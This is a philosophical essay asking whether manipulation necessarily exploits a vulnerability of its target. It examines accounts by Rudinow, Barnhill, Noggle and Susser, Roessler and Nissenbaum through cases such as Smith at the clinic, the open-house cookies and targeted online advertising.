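# Does manipulation always exploit a vulnerability?

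## What the question asks

Manipulation is a way of getting people to believe, feel or do something. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, in which one person gives another reasons, and from coercion, in which one person forces another to act. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) traces the earliest English record of the word in this sense to 1828 and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s. Interest grew after 2000, when Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein began to promote "nudges", small changes in how governments or firms present a choice, which steer people without forbidding them anything. Critics asked whether nudging was manipulation, but there was no agreed account of manipulation to settle the question.

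One natural view, the exploitation view, is that manipulation necessarily involves deliberately exploiting a vulnerability of the target to serve the manipulator's ends. The target is whoever is influenced, and the manipulator is whoever influences them. The manipulator is normally a person, though the same question arises for software. A vulnerability is a lasting or momentary feature of the target that can lead their decisions astray.

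### Irving and Tonya

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with a hypothetical example. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He has tried reasoning with her and failed, and he does not want to use force. He can still make her feel guilty about her plan, exaggerate the advantages of the course he prefers, nag her until she gives in, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his, which is commonly called gaslighting. The entry lists ten such tactics and notes that not everyone will count all of them as manipulation. The circumstances can matter too, since making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulative if her plan is seriously immoral.

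An example in *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) involves two people who try to get money from Valerie without manipulating her. Cody tells her to hand over her money or lose her life, while Rick, a charity worker, asks for a donation and explains why she ought to help people in need. Rick gives her a reason to weigh, and Cody gives her one that he means to be irresistible. Coercion in this sense leaves its victim no acceptable alternative, as the philosopher Allen Wood puts it. Harrison (2015) discusses Wood's chapter "Coercion, Manipulation, Exploitation" (2014) in *Manipulation*, a review of the volume in which it appeared.

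Irving's tactics lie somewhere between Rick's and Cody's. When he nags, Tonya can keep refusing, though that brings more nagging. When he exaggerates, he gives her what looks like a reason but is weaker than it appears. Philosophers often sort manipulation into pressure, which resembles coercion, and trickery, which resembles deception. In either form, manipulation "influences choice without quite removing it", according to Wood, whom Jongepier and Klenk (2022) quote in *Online manipulation*.

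None of this defines manipulation, because much harmless behaviour also lies between persuasion and coercion. A man who wears cologne on a date hopes to influence his companion without threatening or arguing. Todd expects many people to be reluctant to call the man a manipulator. Graphic pictures of the damage done by smoking may give smokers no new information, but they are not obviously manipulative either. An account of manipulation therefore has to specify which part of this middle ground counts as manipulation. On the exploitation view, it is the part where the influence works through a vulnerability.

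### What would count as an answer

A necessary condition of manipulation is present in every case of it. Any influence that meets a sufficient condition is manipulation. A typical means is weaker than either, since it is only what manipulators usually do.

A feature can be typical of manipulation without being necessary or sufficient for it, and harm seems to be an example. Jongepier and Klenk observe that manipulation typically goes against the target's interests, as when Iago leads Othello to kill his wife in Shakespeare's play. But many nudges that people regard as manipulative aim at the good of the person nudged, so harm does not seem necessary. It is not sufficient either, because coercion also harms people.

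The word "always" makes this a question about whether exploiting a vulnerability is necessary for manipulation. One clear case of manipulation in which nobody exploits a vulnerability would refute the exploitation view, while no number of cases in which somebody does would prove it. Its defenders need not claim that exploiting a vulnerability is also sufficient for manipulation, and they would be unwise to, because Cody coerces rather than manipulates Valerie when he works on her fear of death, which is on some readings a vulnerability.

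A weaker view is that manipulation typically exploits vulnerabilities but doesn't have to. This fits the suspicion, which Jongepier and Klenk take seriously, that manipulation is a cluster concept with no necessary features. On that account, people apply the word to whatever sufficiently resembles the clear cases. Jongepier and Klenk compare manipulation to mountains, which geologists study even though nobody can define them exactly. If manipulation is a cluster concept, exploiting a vulnerability can make a case more clearly manipulative, but not all manipulation has to involve it.

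Arguments about whether manipulation must exploit a vulnerability mostly rely on cases. Someone proposes a definition, someone else describes an episode that seems to contradict it, and readers judge intuitively whether the episode is manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk warn that these intuitions may be peculiar to philosophers from rich Western societies. A counterexample is therefore only as strong as the agreement that it is manipulation, and there is little agreement about several of the disputed cases.

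What manipulation is and why it is wrong are different questions, and a claim about vulnerability might answer either. Someone could hold that the worst manipulation is so bad because it preys on weakness, and also that milder manipulation doesn't prey on weakness at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two questions with a variation on its example of Tonya and Irving. Tonya is now a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. He clearly manipulates her, but he seems justified. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. More think there is a presumption against it that special circumstances can defeat or outweigh.

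### Four conditions in one view

The exploitation view runs together four conditions:

- The target has a vulnerability.
- The influence works through that vulnerability.
- The manipulator uses it deliberately.
- The use serves the manipulator's ends.

A philosopher can accept or reject each of these as a requirement independently of the others, except that an influence cannot work through a vulnerability that is not there. Everybody has some weakness, so requiring only that one be present is easy to meet. Requiring that the influence work through it is much more demanding. A man who nags out of habit may wear his wife down without ever having planned to use her tiredness. If he nags her into seeing a doctor, he may use her tiredness deliberately and for her sake.

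In a case of Cohen's, some of the conditions are met but others may not be. Michael has excellent advice for Rachel: she should stop looking for work in a bad market and take a master's degree, as he intends to do. But Rachel has a compulsive need to act contrary to whatever Michael does, so he advises her with a straight face and an unenthusiastic voice to stop her guessing his plans. Cohen judges that Michael acts manipulatively. Rachel has a vulnerability, and Michael deliberately takes account of it, but he seeks nothing for himself. It is also not obvious that his influence works through her compulsion, because if all goes well the compulsion is never triggered and the good advice persuades her. A defender of the exploitation view could reply that Michael relies on some other weakness, perhaps Rachel's habit of reading his plans from his tone, or could deny that tact of this kind is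 manipulation.

The phrase "the manipulator's ends" is also ambiguous. If it means the manipulator's own benefit, Michael doesn't meet the condition. If it means any goal the manipulator has adopted, he does, because he wants Rachel to take the degree. But on that reading, nearly everyone who tries to influence someone would meet the condition too.

Few authors assert all four conditions. Wood is a useful example because vulnerability is central to his account of exploitation. His account of manipulation is based on what happens to the victim's freedom. Harrison points out that manipulation, on this account, does not require a manipulator, so it cannot require deliberate use or service to anyone's ends. Marcia Baron, another contributor to the same volume, objects to the parallel claim that coercion does not require a coercer. She argues that people more naturally call such cases force, and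 Harrison agrees. A barking dog and a threatening stranger may each make someone cross the road, but only the stranger wrongs that person.

### Kinds of vulnerability

Nearly everyone shares some vulnerabilities. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, though the figures are equivalent. Psychologists call this a framing effect. A surgeon who wants the patient to agree can cite the survival rate. Some defenders of nudges reply that the surgeon has to use one wording or the other, so choosing it deliberately is not manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the analogy of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

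Other vulnerabilities are personal. In one of Irving's ten tactics, he finds some aspect of Tonya's plan that she fears and heightens the fear until she changes her mind. The same words might not affect someone else. Todd suspects that people hesitate to call cologne or ordinary advertising manipulative partly because it relies on general facts about human psychology and not on special knowledge of the target. On his suggestion, targeting (choosing whom to influence, or how, based on that person's particular vulnerabilities) would be a mark of the clearer cases of manipulation. But it would be hard to make targeting a requirement, because nagging works on most people and Irving can try it without knowing much about Tonya.

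A vulnerability can also be temporary. Someone exhausted at the end of the day may agree to something they would have refused that morning. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has observed that a person whose resistance to temptation has worn down may form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. A manipulator who knows that this weakness passes with a night's sleep will act before then.

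Finally, manipulators can create the vulnerability they use. Gaslighting and "negging" (making people feel bad about themselves) leave the target less able to trust her own judgment and so easier to manipulate the next time. These tactics pose a small puzzle for the exploitation view. Once Irving has made Tonya doubt herself, he can exploit the doubt, but he could not have exploited it while he was producing it. His first manipulation either exploited an earlier vulnerability, such as her trust in him, or exploited none.

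Vulnerability in any of these forms is different from being the weaker party. People who are poor, desperate or without political power may well be easier to manipulate. But children also manipulate their parents, and prisoners manipulate their guards, often because they have no other effective way to get what they want. A teenager who nags a parent into buying a new phone has far less power than the parent.

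These examples leave open how broadly to define "vulnerability". It could mean any susceptibility to influence, only weaknesses that most adults lack, or dispositions to decide in ways the target would reject on reflection. Much of the disagreement about the exploitation view depends on which definition is chosen.

### Two senses of exploitation

"Exploit" is ambiguous too. To exploit a feature of someone can mean to use it to get a result (the weaker sense) or to take unfair advantage (the stronger sense). The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Exploitation* (2001) is mainly about the stronger sense. It illustrates the weaker one with a chess player who exploits a gap in an opponent's defence, which nobody condemns.

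Wood worked out a position between the two in an earlier article, *Exploitation* (1995). He argues that to exploit a person is to use her or her capacities by taking advantage of a vulnerability. Exploitation in this sense is not unjust by definition, although he thinks it is nearly always bad, and he says we find it shameful to exploit others and degrading to be exploited. On this definition, anyone who says that manipulators exploit people implies that those people are vulnerable. This doesn't prove the exploitation view, because the dispute is about whether manipulators must exploit people in Wood's sense.

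In the 2014 chapter, Wood defends the same neutrality for "coercion", "manipulation" and "exploitation". A moralized definition makes wrongness part of a word's meaning, as in defining murder as wrongful homicide. Wood prefers to define these words without reference to wrongness, so that they refer to objective facts which can then be reasons for condemning or approving what someone did. A critic who says that social media are bad because they manipulate their users would explain nothing if "manipulate" just meant "influence wrongly". Wood also describes a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation when he could have called in security guards, and we might well applaud him for it.

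Jongepier and Klenk note that one could reply to the heckler case by saying that the manipulation may still be wrong to some degree, but that something else outweighs the wrong. The argument from explanation seems harder to answer, but it applies only to definitions that declare every instance of manipulation wrong. A definition that mentions deception, for example, can help explain why manipulation has a bad reputation without making that claim.

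A definition that mentions exploitation may or may not do the same, depending on what "exploitation" means. If it means taking unfair advantage, the exploitation view implies that every manipulator treats the target unfairly. The interrogator who plays on a terrorist's fears to find a bomb is then a difficult case for the view, because he manipulates her but it is far from clear that he treats her unfairly. If exploitation just means use, the interrogator fits the view, since he uses her fears. An opponent then has to find a case of manipulation in which nobody uses a vulnerability.

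## Manipulation as playing on a weakness

Joel Rudinow's "Manipulation", published in *Ethics* in 1978, is one of the earliest philosophical analyses of manipulation. Rudinow tests a broad definition against examples and then narrows it. Weakness is central to his final definition, though the definition is not quite the exploitation view.

### Smith and Jones

In one of Rudinow's examples, Smith asks the admitting officer at a psychiatric clinic to take him in. He says he has had another terrible fight with his wife and will end up drunk, brawling, and finally in the emergency ward or in jail if the clinic turns him away. The officer refuses because the clinic is already overburdened. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later he returns with policemen, who say they have talked him down from the tower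 and suggest keeping him overnight for observation. Smith gets a bed. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, quotes the passage and Rudinow's verdict that Smith "intuitively beyond question" manipulated both the officer and the policemen.

Smith deceives the policemen into believing he is a suicide risk. But he told the officer the plan himself, so if he manipulates the officer too, he must do it by some means other than deception.

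Another of Rudinow's examples involves even less deception. Jones has not spent an evening at home in two weeks and is about to leave for his weekly poker game. His wife appears in a see-through nightie and begins to seduce him. Jones protests that she isn't really interested in sex, since they have had more of it in those two weeks than ever before, and accuses her of manipulating him into staying. She immediately admits it. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a 2012 workshop draft, agrees with Rudinow that this seems to be manipulation. Jones's wife conceals nothing and makes no threats. She relies on a desire that he would rather not have at that moment, and Barnhill observes that people ordinarily think of sexual desire as a weakness, whether or not they should.

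### From pressure to weakness

Rudinow's first definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, covers all of this. On this definition, someone attempts to manipulate another person if and only if he attempts to influence that person's behaviour "by means of deception or pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness". Including "pressure" makes the definition too broad, because a great deal of pressure is not manipulative. Cody's threat to Valerie puts pressure on her, but it is coercion. An employer who offers a bonus for working on Sunday also puts some pressure on the staff, but is only making an offer.

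To deal with this, Rudinow distinguishes resistible from irresistible incentives. An irresistible incentive is, roughly, one that nobody could reasonably expect a person to turn down. Cody's threat is irresistible because it works on practically everyone, so he needs to know nothing about Valerie in particular. Most people can turn down a resistible incentive, so someone who uses one can normally only hope that the target finds it worth accepting. If he counts on it to overcome the target's refusal, he must think that this target is less able to refuse than most people. Rudinow concludes that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist.

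In their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient does not take a certain drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course but feels intimidated, and takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. They count this as manipulation because it lies between persuasion and coercion. Rudinow requires more. Patients can generally put up with a doctor's displeasure, so on his view the doctor manipulates only if he believes that this patient is too timid or deferential to do so. If the doctor has never thought about it and just lets his irritation show, he doesn't manipulate the patient, even though the patient gives in. That seems defensible but not obvious, since a doctor can get used to relying on deference without ever thinking of it as a weakness.

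Rudinow requires that manipulative pressure be aimed at a supposed weakness, so he no longer needs to mention pressure separately. His final definition refers only to deception and to playing on a supposed weakness.

According to Barnhill, Rudinow also requires the manipulator to attempt "complex motivation", which means motivating people in a way the manipulator presumes will alter their goals. Simple motivation works with the goals they already have. Rudinow imagines a man at a fork in the road who knowingly sends travellers to Minsk when they ask the way to Pinsk. He deceives them, but they are still trying to get to Pinsk, so on Rudinow's view he does not manipulate them.

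Todd is not satisfied with this. Suppose the man tells the travellers that an accident has closed the road to Pinsk and that they had better go to Minsk. He has apparently changed their goal by deceiving them, yet Todd expects them to feel duped, not manipulated, when they find out. One could answer that they still wanted to reach Pinsk and only gave up on it for the day. But Jones still liked poker too, and if someone can set a goal aside for an evening and still have it, it is no longer clear that Jones's wife changed any of his goals.

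The restriction may still be useful for excluding bullying. In Barnhill's example, you and a stranger grab the same coat at a clearance sale. The stranger glares and says you'll be sorry if you don't let go. You don't believe he would hurt you, but you let go anyway. Barnhill calls this intimidation, not manipulation, although the stranger benefits from your timidity. She notes that Rudinow could exclude the case because he counts something as a motivation only if it is part of an acceptable explanation of what the person did, and irrational fear of a glare is not. But this test is hard to apply consistently. Cancelling a holiday out of unwarranted guilt is no more reasonable than giving up a coat because of a glare, yet the guilt trip is a standard example of manipulation.

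### Mistakes about weakness

Rudinow writes of a "supposed" weakness, so on his account an attempt to manipulate requires only that the manipulator believe there is one. Suppose an assistant thinks his manager is vain and praises her taste before asking for Friday off. She isn't vain, the praise has no effect, and she says no. He has still attempted to manipulate her, even though she had no vulnerability for him to exploit, much as a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket has attempted theft.

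A defender of the exploitation view can answer this by restricting the view to manipulation that succeeds. Barnhill herself treats "manipulate" as a success term, so that trying to manipulate someone is not yet manipulating them. Cases in which the assistant is wrong about his manager but gets his Friday anyway are more awkward. If she sees through the praise but agrees because it is a quiet week, he hasn't manipulated her. If she is lonely and any friendly word would have won her over, he does seem to have manipulated her, through a weakness he didn't know about. It is harder to say whether he exploited her loneliness deliberately, because he expected his praise to work on some weakness but was wrong about which one. Anyone who holds that manipulators deliberately exploit a vulnerability has to decide how accurately the manipulator must identify it.

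A manipulator can also correctly identify a trait but mistake it for a weakness. Suppose a son thinks his mother's generosity is foolish, and he appeals to it when he really needs money. Her generosity is in fact admirable. On Rudinow's definition, he is attempting to manipulate her if he means to change her goals, even if a friend who respected her could have made the same request in the same words without manipulating her. The son's contempt may justify calling his attempt manipulative. But his mother gives for good reasons, since he needs the money, and it would be odd to say that he succeeded in manipulating her. So believing that someone has a weakness may be enough to make an attempt manipulative, but manipulation of this kind seems to succeed only if the weakness is real.

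Rudinow's other clause is a bigger departure from the exploitation view. He requires either deception or playing on a supposed weakness, so deceiving people in order to change their goals is enough. Smith manipulates the policemen by deceiving them with his behaviour, whatever their weaknesses. Rudinow's definition therefore does not make weakness necessary for manipulation, unless being deceivable is itself a weakness.

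Several later philosophers have also given either-or definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects to such definitions in general because joining two unlike tactics with "or" does not explain what makes them both manipulation. If deception could be shown to play on a weakness too, that would answer the objection, which is one reason to want a version of the view that, unlike Rudinow's, defines manipulation by weakness alone.

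### Manipulable features and contextual weaknesses

Michael Kligman and Charles Culver gave a similar account of manipulative pressure in 1992. In their view, influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying in good faith to convince the target that an action fits the target's own rational assessment of the outcomes. He instead tries to engineer agreement through calculated pressure on "what he presumes to be the manipulable features" of the target's motivation. Coercion, by contrast, uses incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist.

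"Presumes" has the same role here as Rudinow's "supposed". But "manipulable features" covers more than weaknesses. A manipulator can put pressure on a strong sense of duty, for example, which is usually a virtue. The wider phrase avoids calling such traits weaknesses, but it is nearly circular, because one has to know what manipulation is to know which features are manipulable. It also isn't clear that Kligman and Culver meant to describe all manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia cautions that most authors who analyse manipulation as pressure claim only that some manipulation takes that form.

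Barnhill's draft gives the purest version of this view, with no separate clause for deception. On her definition, you manipulate people if you intentionally get them to give in to a weakness or to what she calls a contextual weakness. You can also do it in two steps, by first changing the situation so that they have a contextual weakness and then getting them to give in to it. A weakness is a character trait or psychological disposition, such as gullibility or vanity, that makes people likely to fall short of ideals for what to believe, want or feel, in ways that are typically not in their self-interest. A contextual weakness is a trait that is not usually a weakness but is one in the present circumstances.

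She illustrates the last part of the definition with a speech in the US Congress, based on a type of manipulation that the political theorist Robert Goodin identified. The speaker overwhelms her audience with acronyms and government programmes that most citizens have never heard of. Then she holds up a chart with a single red line pointing down and announces that the economy will tank if the bill passes. People who have too much information are usually sensible to look for a simple way of organising it. The speaker creates conditions in which this habit misleads them, and then supplies a biased way of organising the information.

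This suggests a way to handle the puzzle about gaslighting, where the manipulator first has to produce the self-doubt. Under Barnhill's wording, creating the weakness and using it can be two stages of one manipulation. The puzzle remains if Irving makes Tonya doubt herself but never uses the doubt, because this part of the definition doesn't cover creating a weakness without using it.

It is unclear how central weakness is to Barnhill's account. She offers the formulation as a more intuitive version of a longer account in terms of ideals, but she calls the longer account the correct one. The definition in her published 2014 chapter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes it, refers to ideals and self-interest but not to weakness or intention. If "weakness" just means a disposition to fall short of certain ideals, a critic can say that the ideals explain why something is manipulation and that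 "weakness" is a convenient label for falling short of them.

### What weakness explains

The best argument for these views is that they explain why similar influences can seem manipulative in one setting and innocent in another. Barnhill presents pairs of such cases. In one pair, somebody bakes cookies before an open house because the smell will make visitors more inclined to buy the house, and a bakery puts fresh cookies in an open window because the smell will draw in passers-by. Barnhill judges that only the home-seller manipulates. The smell of cookies is an acceptable reason to buy cookies but a bad reason to buy a house, so only the home-seller relies on a disposition that leads people astray in the decision at hand.

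The same person could walk past the bakery and visit the house on the same afternoon. Weakness in this sense is therefore relative to a decision, and it can be common. Barnhill says that some manipulation takes advantage of widely shared dispositions, which conflicts with Todd's suggestion that the clearer cases involve targeting.

Other cases do depend on the individual. Barnhill invents several about President George W. Bush, loosely inspired by a passage in Jane Mayer's book *The Dark Side*. In one, Vice President Cheney wins Bush's approval for torture, illegal wiretapping and the invasion of Iraq by praising him as a man who makes the tough decisions others lack the courage to make. This works because the fictional Bush is insecure and needs to see himself as tough. In another, the adviser Karl Rove tells him that the same policies will help him get re-elected, which he wants. Barnhill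 counts the flattery as manipulation and the advice as ordinary persuasion. Both men get the president to do the same terrible things, so the difference cannot lie in the result. But Cheney's flattery would probably have had little effect on a president who was secure about his courage.

Weakness also helps distinguish manipulative pressure from an ordinary offer. If a man offers to buy a colleague drinks all evening in return for help with a report, that is normally a friendly bargain. If he knows that she is struggling to give up alcohol and chooses drinks for that reason, he manipulates her. On a theory based only on the size of the incentive, the two offers would be equivalent, since the drinks cost the same. Rudinow explains that in the second case the man directs a normally resistible incentive at someone he thinks cannot resist it.

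### Does the admitting officer have a weakness?

Rudinow's opening example is a problem for this view. Smith told the admitting officer what he was about to do, so on this view, if he manipulated the officer, he did it by playing on a weakness, and a weakness is hard to find. The officer was not gullible or soft-hearted, since he had already heard Smith's story and refused to admit him. Once the police had brought Smith down from a water tower, admitting him for a night may well have been the right decision. Noggle describes Smith as leaving the officer with no viable alternative.

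A defender of Rudinow's view might say that the officer's weakness is his fear of being blamed if he sends Smith away and Smith then jumps, but almost any conscientious officer would have that fear, and would be right to. If any officer would have given in, the incentive looks irresistible, and Smith's treatment of the officer belongs with coercion by Rudinow's own distinction. To call it manipulation, Rudinow would need some feature of this officer that made him give in where others would have held out, and the story does not include one. Calling the officer vulnerable because his job makes him answerable for what happens to the people he turns away would stretch the word to include a person's circumstances, and being answerable for patients did not distort his judgment.

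The usual reply is that Smith acts on the officer's situation and not on his mind. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) hesitated to call this manipulation and preferred "maneuvering" or perhaps "railroading". He compared it to herding cattle, and said manipulation proper is more like riding a horse, because the manipulator influences the victim from the inside. He described Rudinow's cases in general as cases of altered circumstances. That description fits the officer's case better than Jones's, because Jones's wife tempts him and Noggle himself counts temptation as a form of manipulation.

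By 2021 Noggle had adopted broader terminology, in which Smith manipulates the policemen psychologically and the officer situationally. Situational manipulation gets people to act by changing their options or circumstances, without tampering with their thinking. Noggle gives the political example of a wrecking amendment, which opponents attach to a bill to make it so unappealing that its supporters vote it down. Those supporters need not have any weakness, since they may be right to vote against the amended bill. Noggle also includes tactics that change nobody's decision, such as gerrymandering, where a party redraws electoral districts so that the same votes give it more seats.

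Barnhill draws a slightly different line between manipulating a person and manipulating a situation. Baking cookies before an open house changes the situation, but she counts it as manipulating a person because it works by getting visitors to respond less than ideally. When someone manipulates a situation, the response they want becomes the ideal one. In her example, one partner wants to go camping and the other doesn't. During the discussion, the first partner calls out to the children to ask who wants to go on a camping trip. The children cheer, and the reluctant partner agrees so as not to disappoint them. Barnhill has no doubt that this is manipulation, but she sets it aside because she has no single account that covers both kinds.

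Someone who wants to understand what Iago does to Othello can reasonably set such cases aside. But this is less satisfactory as a defence of the claim that manipulation always exploits a vulnerability, because it narrows the claim to psychological manipulation. Noggle leaves open whether the two kinds of manipulation are the same phenomenon, closely related, or unrelated despite sharing a name. If they share only the name, the officer is no counterexample. But the reluctant partner would probably complain of being manipulated, just as Jones complains about his wife, and it would take some argument to show that they mean different things by the word.

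## Manipulation as the covert exploitation of vulnerabilities

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give an account of manipulation that requires the manipulator to hide the influence from the target. They developed it to explain what is wrong with some kinds of online advertising. It would exclude both Smith and Jones's wife, whom Rudinow counted as manipulators. Smith told the admitting officer exactly what he was going to do, and Jones's wife admitted that she was manipulating her husband as soon as he accused her.

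On their definition, to manipulate people is to influence their decisions intentionally and covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Influence is covert in their sense if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. The definition seems to include every condition of the exploitation view except the one about the manipulator's ends, and it adds two requirements, covertness and targeting.

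### Part of the definition or the usual method?

The same three authors published a longer paper that year, *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, with a shorter definition that doesn't mention vulnerabilities. It defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making", and the manipulator must intend the influence to be hidden. The authors call exploiting vulnerabilities the "primary means" of manipulation, but later state that hiddenness is, strictly speaking, the only necessary condition. In their view, targeting makes manipulation more effective and more worrying, but a hidden influence applied to everyone alike is still manipulation.

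That seems to settle their official position, since the shorter paper refers readers to the longer one for a full defence of the account. The shorter paper also presents its definition as a fuller way of saying that manipulation is hidden influence. It says that manipulative practices "often" exploit vulnerabilities, and "often" would be an odd word for a necessary condition. But the authors are not entirely consistent. In the introduction to the longer paper, they write that manipulation works by exploiting the target's weaknesses to steer decisions towards the manipulator's ends, which is very close to the exploitation view. Their test for nudges also counts a nudge as manipulative if it is both hidden and exploits vulnerabilities.

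The two definitions could still cover the same cases. If hidden influence can affect someone's decision only by exploiting a vulnerability, then all manipulation exploits one, whether or not the definition says so. Susser and colleagues never directly argue that hidden influence works only this way, and one of their own examples casts doubt on it.

### How a hidden influence gets in

On this account, persuasion and coercion are both done openly. Susser and colleagues imagine a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late in the summer. Whether she offers them overtime pay or threatens to fire them, they understand what she is doing. Even people who give in to a threat can usually explain afterwards why they did it.

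Suppose instead that the manager threatens to fire her staff although she has no authority to do so. The staff know that she is influencing them but are wrong about how, and the authors count this as manipulation. So an influence can be covert in the relevant sense even if the target knows that somebody is exerting it.

Susser and colleagues say that this kind of deception exploits the target's lack of perfect information, which they regard as a vulnerability. If they are right, a single idea covers both deception and playing on weakness, for which Rudinow needed separate clauses. But nobody has perfect information, so everyone is always vulnerable in this way, and it is debatable whether the word "vulnerability" should apply so broadly.

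Manipulators can also succeed without relying on false beliefs. People give too much weight to whatever they can easily recall (the availability heuristic), let irrelevant information affect their estimates (anchoring), and tend to go along with what others have done. A manipulator can exploit any of these biases while telling the truth, for instance by reminding someone of an unimportant fact just before a decision. Manipulators can also exploit emotions and desires. In one of the authors' examples, a couple disagree, and one partner knows that the other still feels guilty about something unrelated from the week before. Subtly mentioning it may be enough to wear down the other's resolve.

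On this account, exploiting a vulnerability is not sufficient for manipulation. The ride-hailing company Uber has sent messages to drivers who were trying to log off, telling them, for example, that they were $10 away from making $330. Such messages exploit people's preoccupation with goals, even meaningless ones. Susser and colleagues nevertheless judge the messages not to be manipulative, because they are neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They judge Uber's maps of passenger demand more harshly, because the maps mixed up current and predicted demand and so misled drivers about where they could expect higher fares. The messages and the maps both exploit something about the drivers, so the difference must be covertness.

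### Profiles and adaptive interfaces

Rudinow thought in 1978 that manipulators could seldom exploit a weakness without deceiving anyone. He reasoned that people hide their weaknesses, even from themselves, so few would-be manipulators know enough about enough people. Susser and colleagues quote him and reply that technology has removed this obstacle. Companies compile profiles that often contain thousands of data points about each person, and patterns in the data can show the companies when and how to intervene. Patterns across a population may even reveal weaknesses that individuals cannot see in themselves.

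Susser and colleagues' clearest example is Facebook. In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked company document about advertising to teenagers as young as fourteen. According to the newspaper, Facebook could monitor posts, pictures and other activity in real time to work out when young people felt stressed, anxious, useless or like a failure. Facebook called the report misleading. It said the features were meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that it did not use them to target advertisements, but it did not deny that such targeting was possible. Susser and colleagues conclude that the practice described in the document is manipulative "beyond any doubt", and that the only question is whether Facebook engaged in it.

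It is reasonable to use a disputed case this way, provided one remembers how little it establishes about what happened. The practice as described has every feature the authors look for. An advertiser singles out a teenager, waits for a low moment, and relies on the teenager not knowing why the advertisement appeared when it did. But "manipulate" is a success term for these authors, as it is for Barnhill. To show that Facebook or its advertisers had manipulated a particular teenager, one would need evidence that the advertisement affected the teenager's decisions. That evidence is hard to get, so they mostly discuss "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They include in this category the work of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that, according to a co-founder turned whistleblower, used people's Facebook profiles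 to "target their inner demons". How far it succeeded remains unclear.

A profile is useful only to someone who can act on it. Susser's *Invisible Influence*, a conference paper also from 2019, starts from Thaler and Sunstein's suggestion that a cafeteria could put healthy food at eye level, where people are more likely to choose it. He then asks what would happen if the cafeteria arranged its food differently for each person. Websites and apps already work this way, because they can change what they show, and when, as they gather information about each user. He takes one example from Marijn Sax and colleagues' study of health apps. When the fitness app Garmin Connect detects that a user has walked less than usual, it shows a graph of the decline next to a list of ten healthy work habits, one of which is really an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme.

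Susser adds that people stop noticing technology once they get used to it, much as someone hammering focuses on the nail and not the hammer. This may make hidden influence easier, but it doesn't show that any particular influence is hidden. Someone absorbed in their phone may not notice the phone itself but still recognise an advertisement immediately.

### What has to be hidden

Sunstein objects that it is hard to say what a manipulator must hide. Governments put graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. To avoid manipulating smokers, must they explain the psychological mechanisms that make the warnings effective? Susser and colleagues answer that reliable assumptions are enough. Smokers can easily guess that health officials are using fear and disgust to discourage smoking. But suppose it turned out that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that people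 would drink instead. The influence would then be hidden, they say, and the public would rightly feel manipulated.

However, the bribe doesn't change how the picture affects a smoker. The picture still works through fear and disgust, smoking is still dangerous, and only the motive is hidden. On this account, two smokers can respond to the same picture in the same way, through the same susceptibility, even though only one of them is the target of manipulation.

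Hidden purposes also explain some of their verdicts on nudges. They do not think nutrition labels are manipulative, because people understand what the labels are for and the labels encourage deliberation. They have doubts about a campaign in which Minnesota truthfully told its citizens that 90% of Minnesotans paid their taxes, because the purpose of giving this information may have been hidden. The shorter paper calls placing healthy food at eye level "plausibly manipulative" because it is an attempt to use a bias to influence people outside their awareness. They add that the benefits might justify it.

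### The martinis and the calorie articles

The longer paper contains two cases meant to show that covertness is what matters. In both, you love martinis but ought not to drink.

In one case, your friends tempt you with the finest martinis because they don't want to feel like lushes. Susser and colleagues say your friends have not manipulated you. If you cannot resist, they have coerced you. If you can resist but don't, they have persuaded you with bad reasons. And if you give in through weakness of will, the decision was still yours, because you were aware of the struggle and took part in it.

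In the other case, different friends know that you also worry about gaining weight. They hear that you intend to spend the evening drinking, which you agree you should not do. They share articles about the calories in alcohol on Facebook and Twitter, where they know you are likely to see them. You see the articles and decide not to drink. The authors say that these friends have manipulated you, because they have secretly inserted themselves into your decision and redirected it to their own ends. If you found out, you would realise that someone else's reasons had moved you.

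The authors use the contrast to argue against Noggle's view that manipulation moves people's beliefs, desires and emotions away from certain ideals. But the calorie articles are also a problem for the exploitation view, because it is hard to say what vulnerability they exploit. If the articles are accurate, they lead you to a decision you already thought was right.

The obvious candidate for a vulnerability is your worry about your weight. The friends know about it and choose the articles because of it. But a person who worries about gaining weight has good reason to care how many calories are in a martini, so the friends are not using your worry to mislead you, and it leads you to a better decision than you would otherwise have made.

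Perhaps, then, the articles exploit a bias, swaying you only because you have just read them and the calories are fresh in your mind. But the authors do not mention this, and a friend who simply told you the figures over dinner would benefit from the same effect without manipulating you.

Your ignorance of the plot fits Susser and colleagues' text better, because they treat lack of perfect information as a vulnerability. You reasonably assume that your friends share articles because they find them interesting, and the plot depends on that assumption, so Susser and colleagues could say that the friends exploit a vulnerability. But then every hidden influence would exploit one, because anyone from whom you hide something lacks information. The exploitation view would be true of all covert manipulation, but only because "exploiting a vulnerability" had come to mean much the same as "hiding something".

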